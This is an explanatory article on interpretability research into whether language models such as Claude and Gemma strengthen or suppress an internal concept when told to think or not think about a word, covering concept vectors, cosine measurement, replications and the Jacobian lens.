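# Language models strengthening or suppressing internal concepts on instruction

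## How a concept is measured inside a language model

In October 2025, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, reported that telling the company's Claude language models to "think about" a word changes their internal activity while they write something else. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, the models copied out a sentence, for example about a painting, under instructions either to think about an unrelated word such as "aquariums" or not to think about it. On average, the word was represented more strongly in the models' internal activity when they were told to think about it than when they were told not to. Even when they were told not to, it was usually represented more strongly than words that the prompt never mentioned.

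A revised edition of the paper, Lindsey (2026), keeps this experiment as the last of four. The first three test whether a model can read its own internal states. In two of them, Lindsey planted a concept in the model's activity, then tested whether the model detected it and whether it could tell the concept from the text it was given. The third tested whether a model uses its earlier activity to judge if it meant to say a word that the experimenter had inserted into its response. The fourth tests whether a model can change its internal states on request. The model writes the same sentence under both instructions, and Lindsey neither plants a concept nor asks the model what it was thinking, so the result depends entirely on measuring the model's internal activity.

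### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("crookedly" can be split into several, including "ook" and "edly"). For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which changes it slightly. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from Anthropic, describes the first and last layers. At the first layer, the list encodes little more than the token's identity. At the last layer, multiplying the list by a fixed table of numbers gives a score for every possible next token. The layers in between store the results of their computations in the same list.

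Researchers call this running list the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's starting list and the output of every layer so far. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in, where it stays unless a later layer cancels it. Here, an activation means the list at one token and one layer.

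A language model produces an activation, a list of numbers, for each token at each layer. Gemma3-27B, the main model in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), is an open Google model with 62 layers and 5,376 numbers in each activation. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 620 activations containing over three million numbers.

Components called attention heads move information between tokens, reading from one token's stream and writing to another's. Elhage and colleagues treat this as the heads' basic function. This is how a word in the instruction can affect the stream of a token several positions later, such as "painting" or "wall".

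### Why a direction can stand for a word

Researchers look for a direction that corresponds to a concept such as "aquariums", since usually no single number in the list represents it. Three numbers define an arrow in ordinary space, and 5,376 numbers define an arrow in a space of 5,376 dimensions, where the geometry works the same way. The usual working assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis, is that a concept corresponds to a direction in this space and that an activation extends further along the direction when the concept is more strongly present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses cats as an example. Activations for different cats all extend far along directions for furriness and pointed ears, and any one activation extends to varying degrees along thousands of directions at once. This many directions can coexist because two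 directions picked at random in such a large space are almost always close to perpendicular, so the strong presence of one concept adds almost nothing along the direction of another.

The classic evidence that models represent concepts as directions comes from arithmetic on words. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 2013 finding that the step from "man" to "woman" in a model's vector space roughly matches the step from "king" to "queen". Interventions give stronger evidence. In 2024, an Anthropic team found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge inside Claude 3 Sonnet, and strengthening it made the model more likely to write about the bridge.

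The assumption that concepts are directions does not always hold. Some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. Whether a direction fits also depends on which concept is chosen. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, a linear readout could tell black discs from white ones only 62–75% of the time, but could tell "my" discs from "your" discs 99% of the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that "are concepts directions?" is not a well-posed question until someone specifies the concept, the model, the place in the model and the texts.

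So the general hypothesis cannot establish that Claude has a direction for aquariums. Some support comes from the directions Lindsey extracted, since adding one to a model's activations at sufficient strength shifts the model's answer towards the corresponding word.

### The recipe for a concept vector

A concept vector is a direction that stands for one word. Lindsey got it by comparing what the model's activation looks like when the conversation is about that word with what it looks like when the conversation is about other words:

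1. Give the model a short prompt in which the user's turn reads "Tell me about aquariums." and the assistant's turn has only just opened, so that the text ends at the colon of "Assistant:".
2. Record the activation at that final colon, at the layer of interest.
3. Repeat this for 100 baseline words (desks, gondolas, vinegar, justice and so on) and average the 100 activations.
4. Subtract the average from the activation for "aquariums".

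In symbols, with $h_w$ for the activation at the colon when the prompt names the word $w$, and $b_1, \dots, b_{100}$ for the baseline words:

$$v_w = h_w - \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100} h_{b_i}$$

The colon is the same token in every prompt, so any difference between two recordings comes from the word before it. The subtraction removes what all the prompts share: the punctuation, the form of the request, and the fact that an answer is due. This leaves what distinguishes "aquariums" from the average baseline word. Lindsey did this for 50 words from a random list, including dust, sadness, bread and algorithms.

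The paper also builds some vectors from hand-made pairs of prompts, such as one text in capitals and one not. These are harder to produce in a controlled way, because different models may represent different concepts, at different tokens, in response to the same prompt. The "Tell me about" recipe is less subtle, but it runs identically on every word and every model. It has to be repeated for each layer. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that directions can change from layer to layer, so a vector from one layer may measure the concept poorly at another.

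### Cosine similarity

With a vector for "aquariums" in hand, one can take any activation from the copied sentence and ask how far it points the same way. The measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a, v) = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists. The bottom is the product of the two arrows' lengths, each the square root of the sum of that arrow's squared numbers. The result is 1 for arrows that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

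Suppose activations had three numbers instead of thousands (all figures here are invented). The concept vector for "aquariums" is (0, 2, 2), and the model's activation at one token of the copied sentence is (5, 1, 1) under "think about aquariums". Multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results gives 0 + 2 + 2 = 4. The vectors' lengths are √8 ≈ 2.83 and √27 ≈ 5.20, which multiply to about 14.7, so the cosine similarity is 4 / 14.7 ≈ 0.27. The table adds an activation for the "don't think" instruction and a vector for an unrelated word.

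| Invented activation | Cosine with "aquariums" (0, 2, 2) | Cosine with an unrelated word (0, 2, −2) |
|---|---|---|
| "Think": (5, 1, 1) | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| "Don't think": (5, 0.4, 0.2) | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The thinking word is the one the instruction names, here "aquariums". Its cosine is the representation strength, and the difference between the two instructions, 0.27 − 0.08 = 0.19, is the think/don't-think gap. The unrelated word's cosine is about zero under both instructions. Under the "don't think" instruction, "aquariums" is represented more weakly than under the "think" instruction but still more strongly than the unrelated word. Lindsey reported this pattern for most of the Claude models.

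Even the higher score is well below 1 because the aquariums part of the activation is small compared with the first number, 5, which stands for everything else, such as the sentence that the model is copying. If the 5 became a 10 and nothing else changed, the score would fall from 0.27 to 0.14, although the activation would contain as much "aquariums" as before. Cosine similarity measures a concept's share of the activation, so a drop can mean that the concept shrank or that something else grew.

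Cosines between real concept vectors also vary more than the zero in the table suggests. Two random vectors of 5,376 numbers would typically have a cosine of about 0.014 in size. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* applied the same method to 500 words in Gemma3-27B and found that cosines between pairs of concept vectors averaged 0.032, with a standard deviation of 0.281, about twenty times the random figure. A single unrelated word may therefore score well above or below zero, so it would make a poor baseline. Lindsey computed vectors for 100 control words, including islands, pepper and gargoyles, and used their scores to show what level to expect from a word unrelated to the prompt.

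### What the number does not show

A high score means that the activation resembles the vector, but the model may not be representing aquariums, because the vector may carry other meanings too. Lindsey lists this as a limitation of the study. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) points out more generally that a direction recovered from a limited set of examples can pick up other factors that occur alongside the target.

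*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* studies 500 concept vectors from Gemma3-27B. The direction along which they vary most accounts for 18.4% of their variance and does not seem to represent the meaning of any one word. It lies very close to a direction that favours words like "facts" and "knowledge" at one end and "confused" and "ambiguous" at the other. Prompts about concrete objects fall towards the factual end, and prompts about abstract concepts fall towards the uncertain one. A vector for "aquariums" made this way probably includes some of this factual confidence, so an instruction that raised confidence in general could also raise the aquariums score. Control words such as "pepper" and "islands" are a fair defence against this error, since a general shift should move their scores too, but they help less against contamination specific to one word.

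The recording is made at the final colon, when the model is about to talk about aquariums. Subtracting the baseline removes the general readiness to answer, which every baseline prompt shares, but not the readiness to talk about this word in particular. Lindsey uses this in the third experiment, where a planted vector is meant to pass for the model's own plan to say the word. In the fourth, it makes the score ambiguous, because a rise could reflect the idea of aquariums, a tendency to say "aquariums", or both.

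*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* split concept vectors, made by the same method in newer Claude models, into a part built from directions that dispose the model to say particular words and a remainder. The speech-related part held a median of 6–7% of a vector's variance but accounted for nearly all of its effect on what the model said. In one test, the model thought of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then named it, while the experimenters swapped one item for another inside its activations. Swapping only the speech-related part brought the new item into the model's five likeliest answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping only the remainder. Because 6–7% of the variance corresponds to about a quarter of the vector's length, the speech-related part could in principle raise a cosine to about 0.25 by itself, and the cosine with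 the whole vector does not show which part has grown.

Another way to check the recipe is to derive the vectors differently. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports a similar comparison in a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, using one set of concept vectors derived from text and another derived from images. The model wrote a fixed sentence about a photo while the prompt told it either to imagine something else or not to think about it. With the text-derived vectors, the score was higher under the "imagine" instruction than under the other for 95–99% of concepts at layers 37–61. With the image-derived vectors, the figure was 85–93% at layers 37–53. For a concept that neither instruction mentioned, it ranged from 35% to 59%, with no consistent direction. Image-derived vectors surely have quirks too, but probably not the same ones, so the wording of "Tell me about"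 is unlikely to explain the whole effect. This evidence comes from one model of a different kind, and it does not establish what a Claude vector contains.

Lee and colleagues distinguish the claim that someone can read a concept off an activation from the claim that the model uses the concept to produce its output. The literature often conflates the two. Even with better vectors, a cosine is evidence only for the first. Adding a large multiple of the aquariums vector changes what Claude writes, so the direction can affect the output. But this doesn't show whether the weak aquariums signal present while Claude copies out a sentence about a painting has any effect.

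## The experiment and its results

Each trial pairs a sentence to copy with a thinking word. The prompt starts with "Write" and the sentence in quotation marks, continues with "Think about aquariums while you write the sentence", and ends with "Don't write anything else." The other version is identical except that it has "Don't think about aquariums". Lindsey drew the thinking words at random from the 50 described above and the sentences from a list of 50 plain ones, such as "The book fell open to page 217." That allows 2,500 pairs. A few pairs are more closely related than intended (bread is a thinking word, and one sentence mentions fresh bread baking in an oven), but too few of the words appear in a sentence to affect the averages much.

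Lindsey ran the test on nine released Claude models, listed here from oldest to newest: Haiku 3, Sonnet 3, Opus 3, Haiku 3.5, Sonnet 3.5 (new), Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4, Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. The study also used unreleased "helpful-only" variants of these models. Each variant had the same pretraining as the released model, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, but was later trained to avoid refusing requests. Comparing the two can help show whether a result depends on the later training.

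### Who wrote the sentence

Lindsey measured representation strength only on the tokens of the copied sentence, not on the prompt, where the thinking word itself appears. I think Lindsey supplied the copied sentence rather than having the models write it, but the paper is unclear. The main text describes the sentence as the model's response. But the templates in the appendix already include it in the assistant's turn, and in the third experiment the same notation marks a word that Lindsey inserted into the model's response. The appendix also lists how many tokens the models generated in each of the other three experiments, but gives no such number for this one.

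The difference matters because a model that writes freely may not copy the sentence exactly. *Intentional control of internal states in Gemma 3 27B*, a replication with Lindsey's words and sentences on Google's open model, let the model write the sentence itself. The output departed from the sentence in 712 of 2,500 "think" trials, usually because the model had added the word it was told to think about, but in only 4 of 2,500 "don't think" trials. A sentence that mentions dust will score higher on the dust vector, so the replication dropped every pair in which the output had changed. The gap between "think" and "don't think" trials remained in the other 1,784 pairs.

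*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, a replication on 14 open models, supplied the sentence instead of having the models write it, and also found the gap. *Did I See It or Think It?* likewise compared activations on one fixed sentence. When the tokens are the same under every instruction, differences in wording cannot explain differences in the activations. So the effect does not depend on models including the word in their sentences, however Lindsey ran the test.

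### Aquariums and sixteen other examples

For the aquariums example, Lindsey measured Opus 4.1 at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model, where it had been best at detecting planted concepts in the first experiment. Taking the layer from another experiment is a modest safeguard, since picking a layer for its large gap would exaggerate the result.

The aquariums score was high when the model was told to think about aquariums, particularly on certain tokens of the sentence. It was lower, but still slightly above zero, when the model was told not to think about them. Lindsey plots these scores but states in the text only which was higher, not by how much.

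Lindsey also measured sixteen more pairs, drawn at random, at the same layer. On average, the thinking word scored higher under "think", but the curves varied considerably between pairs. Within a sentence, the score tended to jump on particular tokens, and Lindsey saw no obvious pattern in which ones. Under "don't think", the word often scored above the baseline of unrelated words.

The Gemma replication found that the concept was strongest on words like "the", "of" and "in", where the concept word could plausibly come next. In "They watched the sunset from the rooftop", for instance, "blood" could follow "the" but not "sunset". The think/don't-think gap was also largest on these words. This looks like preparation to output the concept word, which a vector recorded just before an answer might pick up. But the replication's graphs use vectors recorded on the concept word itself, in the middle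 of a sentence, so the recording position is unlikely to fully explain the pattern. Nobody has shown that Claude's spikes follow the same pattern.

### Layers and models

To compare models, Lindsey averaged the scores over tokens and over random pairs of words and sentences, at layers spread evenly through each model. All nine models scored above baseline under "think". They all scored lower under "don't think", but most still scored above baseline. The gap between the two conditions typically opens in the second half of the network and shrinks towards the very end.

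The late start could be an artifact of the vectors. Lindsey recorded them at the colon after the request, and little information about the word may have reached that position in the early layers, in which case vectors from those layers would detect the word poorly. The Gemma result counts against this explanation, because even with vectors taken from the word itself, the rise began only around layer 30 of 62 and levelled off after layer 40.

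The models differ most clearly at the final layer, which determines the scores for the next token. By that layer, the thinking word's score has returned to baseline in recent models such as Opus 4 and 4.1, but it stays above baseline in the Claude 3 models. Lindsey calls the first kind of representation "silent" and the second a "motor impulse", as if the older models were about to say the word.

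That label may be too strong. In some of the 14 open models, scores peaked in the last layers, yet the models did not output the word. Words also differed within single models. In Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized model from the Chinese company Alibaba, "mirrors" faded by the final layer but "denim" did not.

Older and less capable Claude models typically had larger gaps. The other three experiments generally showed the reverse, with Opus 4 and 4.1 doing best. This difference is hard to interpret because models' activations vary in how many numbers they contain and what else they represent. Both affect the cosine, so a gap of 0.05 may not mean the same thing in two different models.

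*Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* tried to put the models on a common scale. For each word, it divided the gap at the layer where the gap was largest by the gap's standard deviation across the 50 sentences. This measure showed no clear trend with size among the Qwen3 or Gemma 3 models, although each family had too few models to rule one out. The result doesn't refute Lindsey's observation, since the Claude models differ in age as well as size, but it is a reason not to interpret the larger raw gap as better control.

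### Incentives and control prompts

Lindsey also replaced the instruction with a consequence, such as a reward if the model thinks about aquariums. Other prompts mentioned the word in a positive or negative phrase without asking the model to think about it. The table lists shortened prompts and Lindsey's description of the results in Opus 4.1.

| Positive version | Negative version | Gap in Opus 4.1 |
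|---|---|---|
| Think about aquariums | Don't think about aquariums | Clear |
| If you think about aquariums, you will be rewarded | ... you will be punished | Very similar |
| If you think about aquariums, I will be happy | ... I will be sad | Very similar |
| If you think about aquariums, I will donate to charity | ... to terrorist organizations | Very similar |
| There is such thing as aquariums | There is no such thing as aquariums | Much weaker or absent |
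| I often think about aquariums | I don't often think about aquariums | Much weaker or absent |
| For what it's worth, I often think about aquariums | ... I don't often think about aquariums | Much weaker or absent |
| If I think about aquariums, you will be rewarded | ... you will be punished | Much weaker or absent |

The incentive prompts produce the gap without a direct order or the word "don't". The reward and punishment prompts are identical until the word "rewarded" or "punished", which comes after "aquariums". A language model's activation at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the activation on "aquariums" is the same in both. The gap must therefore arise later, once the model has processed the consequence.

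The results suggest that the gap depends on the model being the one that is supposed to do the thinking, and not just on pleasant phrases strengthening a nearby word and unpleasant ones weakening it. The last row of the table is the strictest test of this. Its prompt differs from the ordinary reward prompt essentially in one word, "I" instead of "you", and keeps the reward, the punishment and the phrase "think about aquariums". If the pleasant and unpleasant wording were enough, the gap should have survived this change, but it was much weaker or absent.

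The two controls that open with a remark about aquariums are looser because they also put the word before the sentence. The "for what it's worth" version keeps the word after the sentence, as in the original prompt. Lindsey describes the four controls as a group, so it is unclear from the text which of them kept a small gap.

The ordering was similar in the 14 open models, where the gap was somewhat smaller for the incentive prompts than for the direct instruction, and much smaller for the controls. The much smaller gap for the controls is therefore not specific to Opus 4.1, though the nearly equal gaps for the direct instruction and the incentives may be.

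None of these prompts separates thinking about a word from preparing to write about it. Lindsey raises this problem with an earlier experiment by Li Ji-An and colleagues, in which models learned from labelled examples to shift their activations along a chosen direction. The prompt in that experiment implied that the model should write matching text, so the activations may have shifted because the model was preparing to write it. Lindsey concedes that the aquariums experiment has a similar weakness, which the instruction "Don't write anything else" is meant to reduce. With Gemma, at least, the word often appeared in the output despite this instruction.

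### Weak points in the design

The biggest gap in the design is that Lindsey did not report a condition in which the model copies the sentence and the prompt never mentions aquariums. Both prompts in the experiment mention aquariums and neither mentions baseline words such as "pepper", so a higher score for aquariums under "don't think" could come from the mention alone.

Later work added a baseline in which the prompt never mentions the concept, with conflicting results. In Gemma 3 27B, the "don't think" score was barely above the baseline, by at most a tenth of the margin under "think". Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) tested Claude with the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which lists the words that an activation disposes the model to say, now or later. A concept that Claude was told not to think about appeared much more strongly than one the prompt never mentioned, though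 less strongly than under "think". The two studies used different models and different measures, and either could explain the disagreement.

Showing that "don't think" suppresses the concept would require checking whether it scores lower than a prompt that mentions aquariums but asks nothing about them. Even a prompt that never mentions aquariums cannot show this. The "for what it's worth" control is close to the prompt needed, but Lindsey compares its two versions with each other and not with "don't think". The gap between "think" and "don't think" might therefore come entirely from "think" strengthening the concept.

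It is also unclear how far above baseline the scores are. *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs* notes that Lindsey used unrelated words as the baseline in the token-by-token graphs but a cosine of zero in the layer-by-layer ones. It also found the exact measure behind the unrelated-word baseline unclear. Such a baseline is commonly drawn as a band of either one standard deviation or one standard error on each side of the average. The first would cover roughly two-thirds of the control words. The second, which describes the uncertainty of the average, would be ten times narrower with 100 words. A thinking word half a standard deviation above the average would be well outside the narrow band, yet about 31 of the 100 control words would still score higher if their scores followed a bell curve. On Gemma, the "think" and "don't think" curves were both almost always inside the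 wide band.

The think/don't-think gap is stronger evidence than these comparisons with a baseline because it uses the same vector on the same sentence under both prompts. A quirk that raises the aquariums score in general should raise it both times and largely cancel out. The Gemma replication found that raw averages looked meaningless until it compared scores in pairs like this.

Lindsey acknowledges using only one or a few prompt templates per experiment and warns that the results may depend significantly on the choice. The incentive prompts help a little, but the model still copies one short sentence with one noun in mind. The 14-model replication also tried "Concentrate on" in place of "Think about", and a statement that the word was irrelevant to the task. These gave no larger gap than the original pair. Copying a sentence cannot test whether the effect holds in long answers or difficult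 tasks.

The nine Claude models are not a controlled series either. As Lindsey points out, they differ in size, pretraining and later training, so the experiment cannot show why the older ones have larger gaps. The helpful-only variants could isolate the effect of later training, but Lindsey draws no conclusion from them in the written discussion of this experiment. Tulu 3 allows a cleaner comparison because it is a family of open models with a saved version from each stage of later training. At both sizes tested, the gap shrank after the stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Later training alone can evidently change the gap, at least in that family.

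Finally, Lindsey did not test whether the change in activations affects the model's behavior. For Opus 4 and 4.1, Lindsey infers from the return to baseline at the final layer that the representation has "effectively no effect" on the output. That doesn't quite follow, because attention heads at later tokens can draw on a token's middle layers, where the signal is still present. The signal could therefore influence the rest of the sentence without reaching the final layer at the token where it arose. A direct test would be to remove the aquariums direction from the middle layers and check what changes.

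Results from the open models hint that the instruction affects the output. Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models assigned a high probability to the correct sentence under both prompts, except at its last token, where all the models did poorly under "think". They often predicted a comma or something similar there, as though the sentence would continue.

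## What could produce the effect, and what later tests found

Lindsey offers an explanation of the think/don't-think gap, labels it as speculation, and leans towards the simplest mechanism that would fit the results. That mechanism relies on processes a language model probably needs for ordinary conversation anyway.

### How the instruction could reach the copied sentence

Some attention heads probably copy information from earlier tokens fairly indiscriminately. Whatever the instruction, they would add a weak representation of "aquariums" to every later token, including those in the sentence about the painting. That would explain why the representation usually stays above baseline even under the "don't think" instruction.

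Explaining the gap requires a further step that makes heads copy more of the word under "think". A head copies more from an earlier token when that token's key, a list of numbers, more closely matches the query, a similar list from the token the head writes to. Lindsey suggests that the model computes how "attention-worthy" a token or sentence is and stores the result along a direction that feeds into the keys. A higher value would make heads copy more from that token or sentence, and "think about" would set it higher than "don't think about".

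A tag on the word "aquariums" in the prompt, which the heads have to read, could explain the effect of the direct instruction, where "think" or "don't think" comes before the word, but not the effect of the incentive prompts, where the activation on "aquariums" is the same in both versions. The difference between those versions would have to come from a later token that already holds a copy of the word, or from the queries in the copied sentence. In Lindsey's example, the instruction tags the tokens of the upcoming sentence. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the explanation, because a tag in the sentence's keys would make other tokens read more from the sentence, whereas the effect requires the sentence's tokens to read more from "aquariums".

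Lindsey also suspects that the mechanism behind this effect developed for some purpose other than silent thinking. People constantly ask models to talk about a topic, or give them a reason to, and an instruction to "think about" one may simply activate the same circuits. The very similar results for instructions and incentives fit this idea. So does the Gemma replication, where the model often wrote the word it was only supposed to think about.

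Lindsey did not trace any of these steps in a model's circuits. Some indirect support comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which identified a small set of attention heads that are unusually good at relaying word-like content between tokens. Switching off these heads, which make up 1% of those in the middle layers, cut the rate at which Claude reported a planted concept from 54% to 9%. Switching off the same number of random heads did not reduce it. These heads could therefore relay the concept, but the researchers did not test the hypothesis by switching them off while comparing "think" and "don't think" instructions. They also say they have not identified the mechanism that selects which concepts get relayed in this form.

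### Why the signal fades in the last layer

In Opus 4 and 4.1, the thinking word's score returns to baseline by the final layer. The model may actively suppress the word to keep it out of the output. Lindsey also suggests that more capable models may simply be more confident about the next token, and that the representation of that token may mask all other representations.

Cosine similarity would fall in both cases, so Lindsey's measurements can't distinguish them. A better test would measure how far the activation extends along the concept vector, without dividing by the activation's total length.

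Later experiments on newer Claude models give each explanation some support. In Sonnet 4.5, the last few layers switch to representing the upcoming token, regardless of what the model was representing before, which looks like drowning out. But models can also use a representation of a word to avoid saying it. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a sentence hinted at a country, such as by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and the model had to name a country that the sentence did *not* describe. Across 63 such items, removing the direction for the hinted answer (in this example, "France") from the earlier middle layers made the model wrongly give that answer about five times as often. The model could still name France when asked which country the sentence did describe.

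That is active avoidance, but in a task where the forbidden word is a likely answer. A model copying a sentence about a painting is unlikely to say "aquariums" anyway, so drowning out seems the simpler explanation there. Neither experiment tested the fade in Opus 4.1.

### The Jacobian lens

Lindsey's concept vectors come from prompts about a word. The Jacobian lens (J-lens) starts from the other end, with what the model might say. Suppose someone nudges the activation at one token and layer very slightly. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final-layer activations at that token and at later ones. A Jacobian is the table of these rates of change, with one entry for each pair of input and output numbers. The researchers averaged it over tokens and over 1,000 texts:

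$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$, and $t'$ is the same token or a later one. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ estimates its average effect on the final layer. The model's usual output table then converts that estimate into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activation generally makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. The averaging matters because, in any single text, an activation might promote a word for reasons specific to that text.

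*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article with a small reproduction, applies the lens to an open Gemma model with 34 layers. The prompt was "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" topped the list at layers 22–24, and words for body parts such as "legs" and "claws" followed at layer 25. The logit lens, an older method that applies the output table directly to the middle layers, detected "spider" only after layer 26.

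Each vocabulary token has its own J-lens vector. The J-space is the part of an activation that can be built by adding a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, and it accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in activations. The lens gives mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and it has no single vector for a word that the model splits into several tokens.

### Holding a thought while copying

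The tests most similar to Lindsey's experiment are those that *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls "directed modulation". The researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". They applied the lens at "ook", in the middle of "crookedly". "Orange" ranked first across a range of layers, and "lemon" sometimes appeared near it. Other layers gave "fruit" and words for the mental act itself, such as "imagine", "thinking" and "focused". In the last layers the list switched to "edly", the token Claude was about to write.

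Next, Claude had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence. At the same token, the readout went from "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers to "nine" and then "seven" in later ones.

Copying a mentioned word forward can't fully explain this, because "orange", "nine" and "seven" aren't in the prompt. The model may have done the sum at the copied tokens, or it may have done it while reading the instruction, with attention heads then carrying the results forward. Heads at a given layer read other tokens at that same layer, so copying could preserve the order from nine to seven across layers.

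A test with two tasks at once suggests that Claude does some of the work at the copied tokens. When Claude had to concentrate on both citrus fruits and farm animals, the two appeared at the same tokens about as often as chance would predict. Where one was among the top ten words, the other was too with probability 0.46, compared with 0.53 in a shuffled control. With citrus fruits and the sum, the probability was 0.09, compared with 0.29 in the control. If heads only moved an already computed "seven" to these tokens, it's unclear why it would displace the fruit when farm animals don't. Adding a second task also affected the sum more. Its answer reached the top five somewhere in the sentence on 72% of trials, down from 95% when Claude had only the sum to do.

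Another experiment tested what kind of representation the instruction changes. Claude read a piece of JavaScript under an instruction to imagine that it was Python, and did similar exercises with verb tense, parts of speech and capital letters. The instruction typically raised the name of the imagined property, such as "python", in the J-lens by several standard deviations. The researchers also measured the property itself in the part of the activation outside the J-space. That measure stayed within roughly one standard deviation of normal, while real Python and the other genuine examples moved it by three to six. Claude seems to have added a label without processing the code as if it were Python.

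This fits Lindsey's guess about circuits for talking about a topic, since the J-space consists of directions that make the model more likely to say particular things. A concept can also enter the J-space without an explicit instruction to think about it. When Claude had to continue a passage with lines of a fixed width, it put the line breaks in about the right places, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When Claude was asked how many characters a line contained, numbers appeared at many tokens of the same passage. Claude used the width in both cases, but the number entered the J-space only when the task required Claude to state it or reason with it.

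### "Ignore", "don't think" and a bare mention

To measure the effect over many trials, the researchers used three kinds of task: thinking of something from a category, working out a sum, and counting the characters in a line. For the first two, a trial counted as a hit if the target ranked first in the J-lens list at any layer and any copied token. The hit rate was close to zero without an instruction. With "think about" instructions, hits were common, and tended to be more common in larger models. With instructions to ignore the target, the hit rate was much lower than with "think about" but still above zero.

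The researchers compare this with the "white bear" effect in people, in which trying to suppress a thought can make it more frequent than if nobody had brought it up. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people who tried not to think about a white bear kept thinking about it. The researchers' evidence has the same weakness as Lindsey's baseline, because only the "ignore" prompt names the concept, so the mention alone might be responsible.

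An appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* addresses this by adding prompts that name the target without asking anything about it. It also tests "ignore" and "don't think" instructions separately, with five to eight phrasings of each type. The table shows the results for the category and arithmetic tasks.

| Prompt | Example | How often the target came top |
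|---|---|---|
| No mention | (none) | Almost never |
| Ignore | "X is irrelevant to this task" | Well below a bare mention |
| Bare mention | Names X with no instruction | On most trials |
| Don't think | "whatever you do, do not think about X" | About as often as a bare mention |
| Focus | "concentrate on X while you write" | Slightly more often than a bare mention |

Most of the strengthening comes from mentioning the concept. Forbidding the thought neither strengthened the concept much beyond that level nor weakened it. The ban failed but didn't clearly backfire, so the name "white bear" slightly overstates the effect. Calling the concept irrelevant did weaken it in every model tested. An attention tag could explain this if "irrelevant" marks a word as safe to skip while an emphatic ban marks it as important, though the researchers didn't test that.

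The line-counting task was harder and did not follow the pattern. In Opus 4.5, the share of top-ranked numbers that matched the true width ranged from 14% to 56% depending on how the "focus" instruction was worded.

### "Damn"

The same researchers looked at what else appears in the J-space when a model is told not to think about something. They tested 40 concepts, 30 famous names such as the Golden Gate Bridge and 10 common nouns, each with a "think" and a "don't think" instruction. They compared the finished Claude model with its base model, the version before any training as an assistant. Both copied the sentence perfectly every time. The researchers counted a word as present if it ranked in the top five at any copied token in the middle or later layers.

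The concept was present on nearly every trial, under both instructions and in both models. Under "don't think", "damn" also appeared on 82% of trials in the finished model and 30% in the base model, and words beginning with "fail" appeared on 93% and 17%, respectively. Neither appeared in either model under "think".

The researchers tentatively interpret this as the model registering that it has failed to suppress the thought. They acknowledge that they haven't shown that the failure causes the words, since the instruction alone might. These data can't settle the question, because suppression almost never succeeded, leaving hardly any successes to compare with the failures. The base model's 30% suggests that the pattern also comes partly from ordinary writing, where an order not to think of something usually leads to someone thinking of it and swearing. Training as an assistant clearly made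 the pattern much stronger, but that doesn't show what triggers the words.

### Fitting the results together

Strong priming by a mere mention is compatible with Lindsey's controls, where neutral remarks about aquariums produced little or no gap between the two versions. Both versions of each control mention the word, so if the mention raised the score equally in both, the gap would be zero however large the rise.

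The bare-mention prompts also provide a baseline that Lindsey's experiment lacked. If a concept is about as strong under "don't think" as when it is merely mentioned, then the gap between the two instructions comes from "think" strengthening the concept, and "don't think" suppresses nothing. That seems the best explanation for recent Claude models. It is less certain for Gemma 3 27B, where the "don't think" score was barely above that of a concept the prompt never mentioned. Either a mention strengthens a concept much less in Gemma than in Claude, or "don't think" does suppress it in Gemma.

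The appendix's counting method may also understate the effect of the "think" instruction. A trial counts as a hit if the concept ranks first at least once, at any combination of token and layer. In a hypothetical sentence with 150 such combinations, the concept might rank first in 60 under "think" and in 2 under "don't think", yet each trial would count as one hit. Lindsey averaged the score over all the tokens, which would preserve the difference.

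Different measures also explain why the two studies seem to disagree about model capability. Lindsey measured the gap between the "think" and "don't think" conditions and found that it was larger in older and less capable models. The J-lens study measured how often "think about" instructions succeeded and found that they did so more often in larger models. A larger model could succeed more often under "think" and still have a smaller gap, if its "don't think" score were higher too. The J-lens tasks also include silent arithmetic, which larger models are likely to do better for reasons unrelated to controlling their activations.

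Telling the model that the word was irrelevant was the one phrasing that clearly worked in Claude, but in the 14 open models it gave no larger gap than "don't think". The models and the measures both differed, so either could explain the discrepancy.

*Did I See It or Think It?*, the most recent test (November 2026), uses Lindsey's cosine measure again. For nearly every concept, the score in the later layers was higher under "imagine" than under "do not think about", while an unrelated concept showed no consistent difference. So the effect still occurs when the model has to process an image as well as write a sentence.

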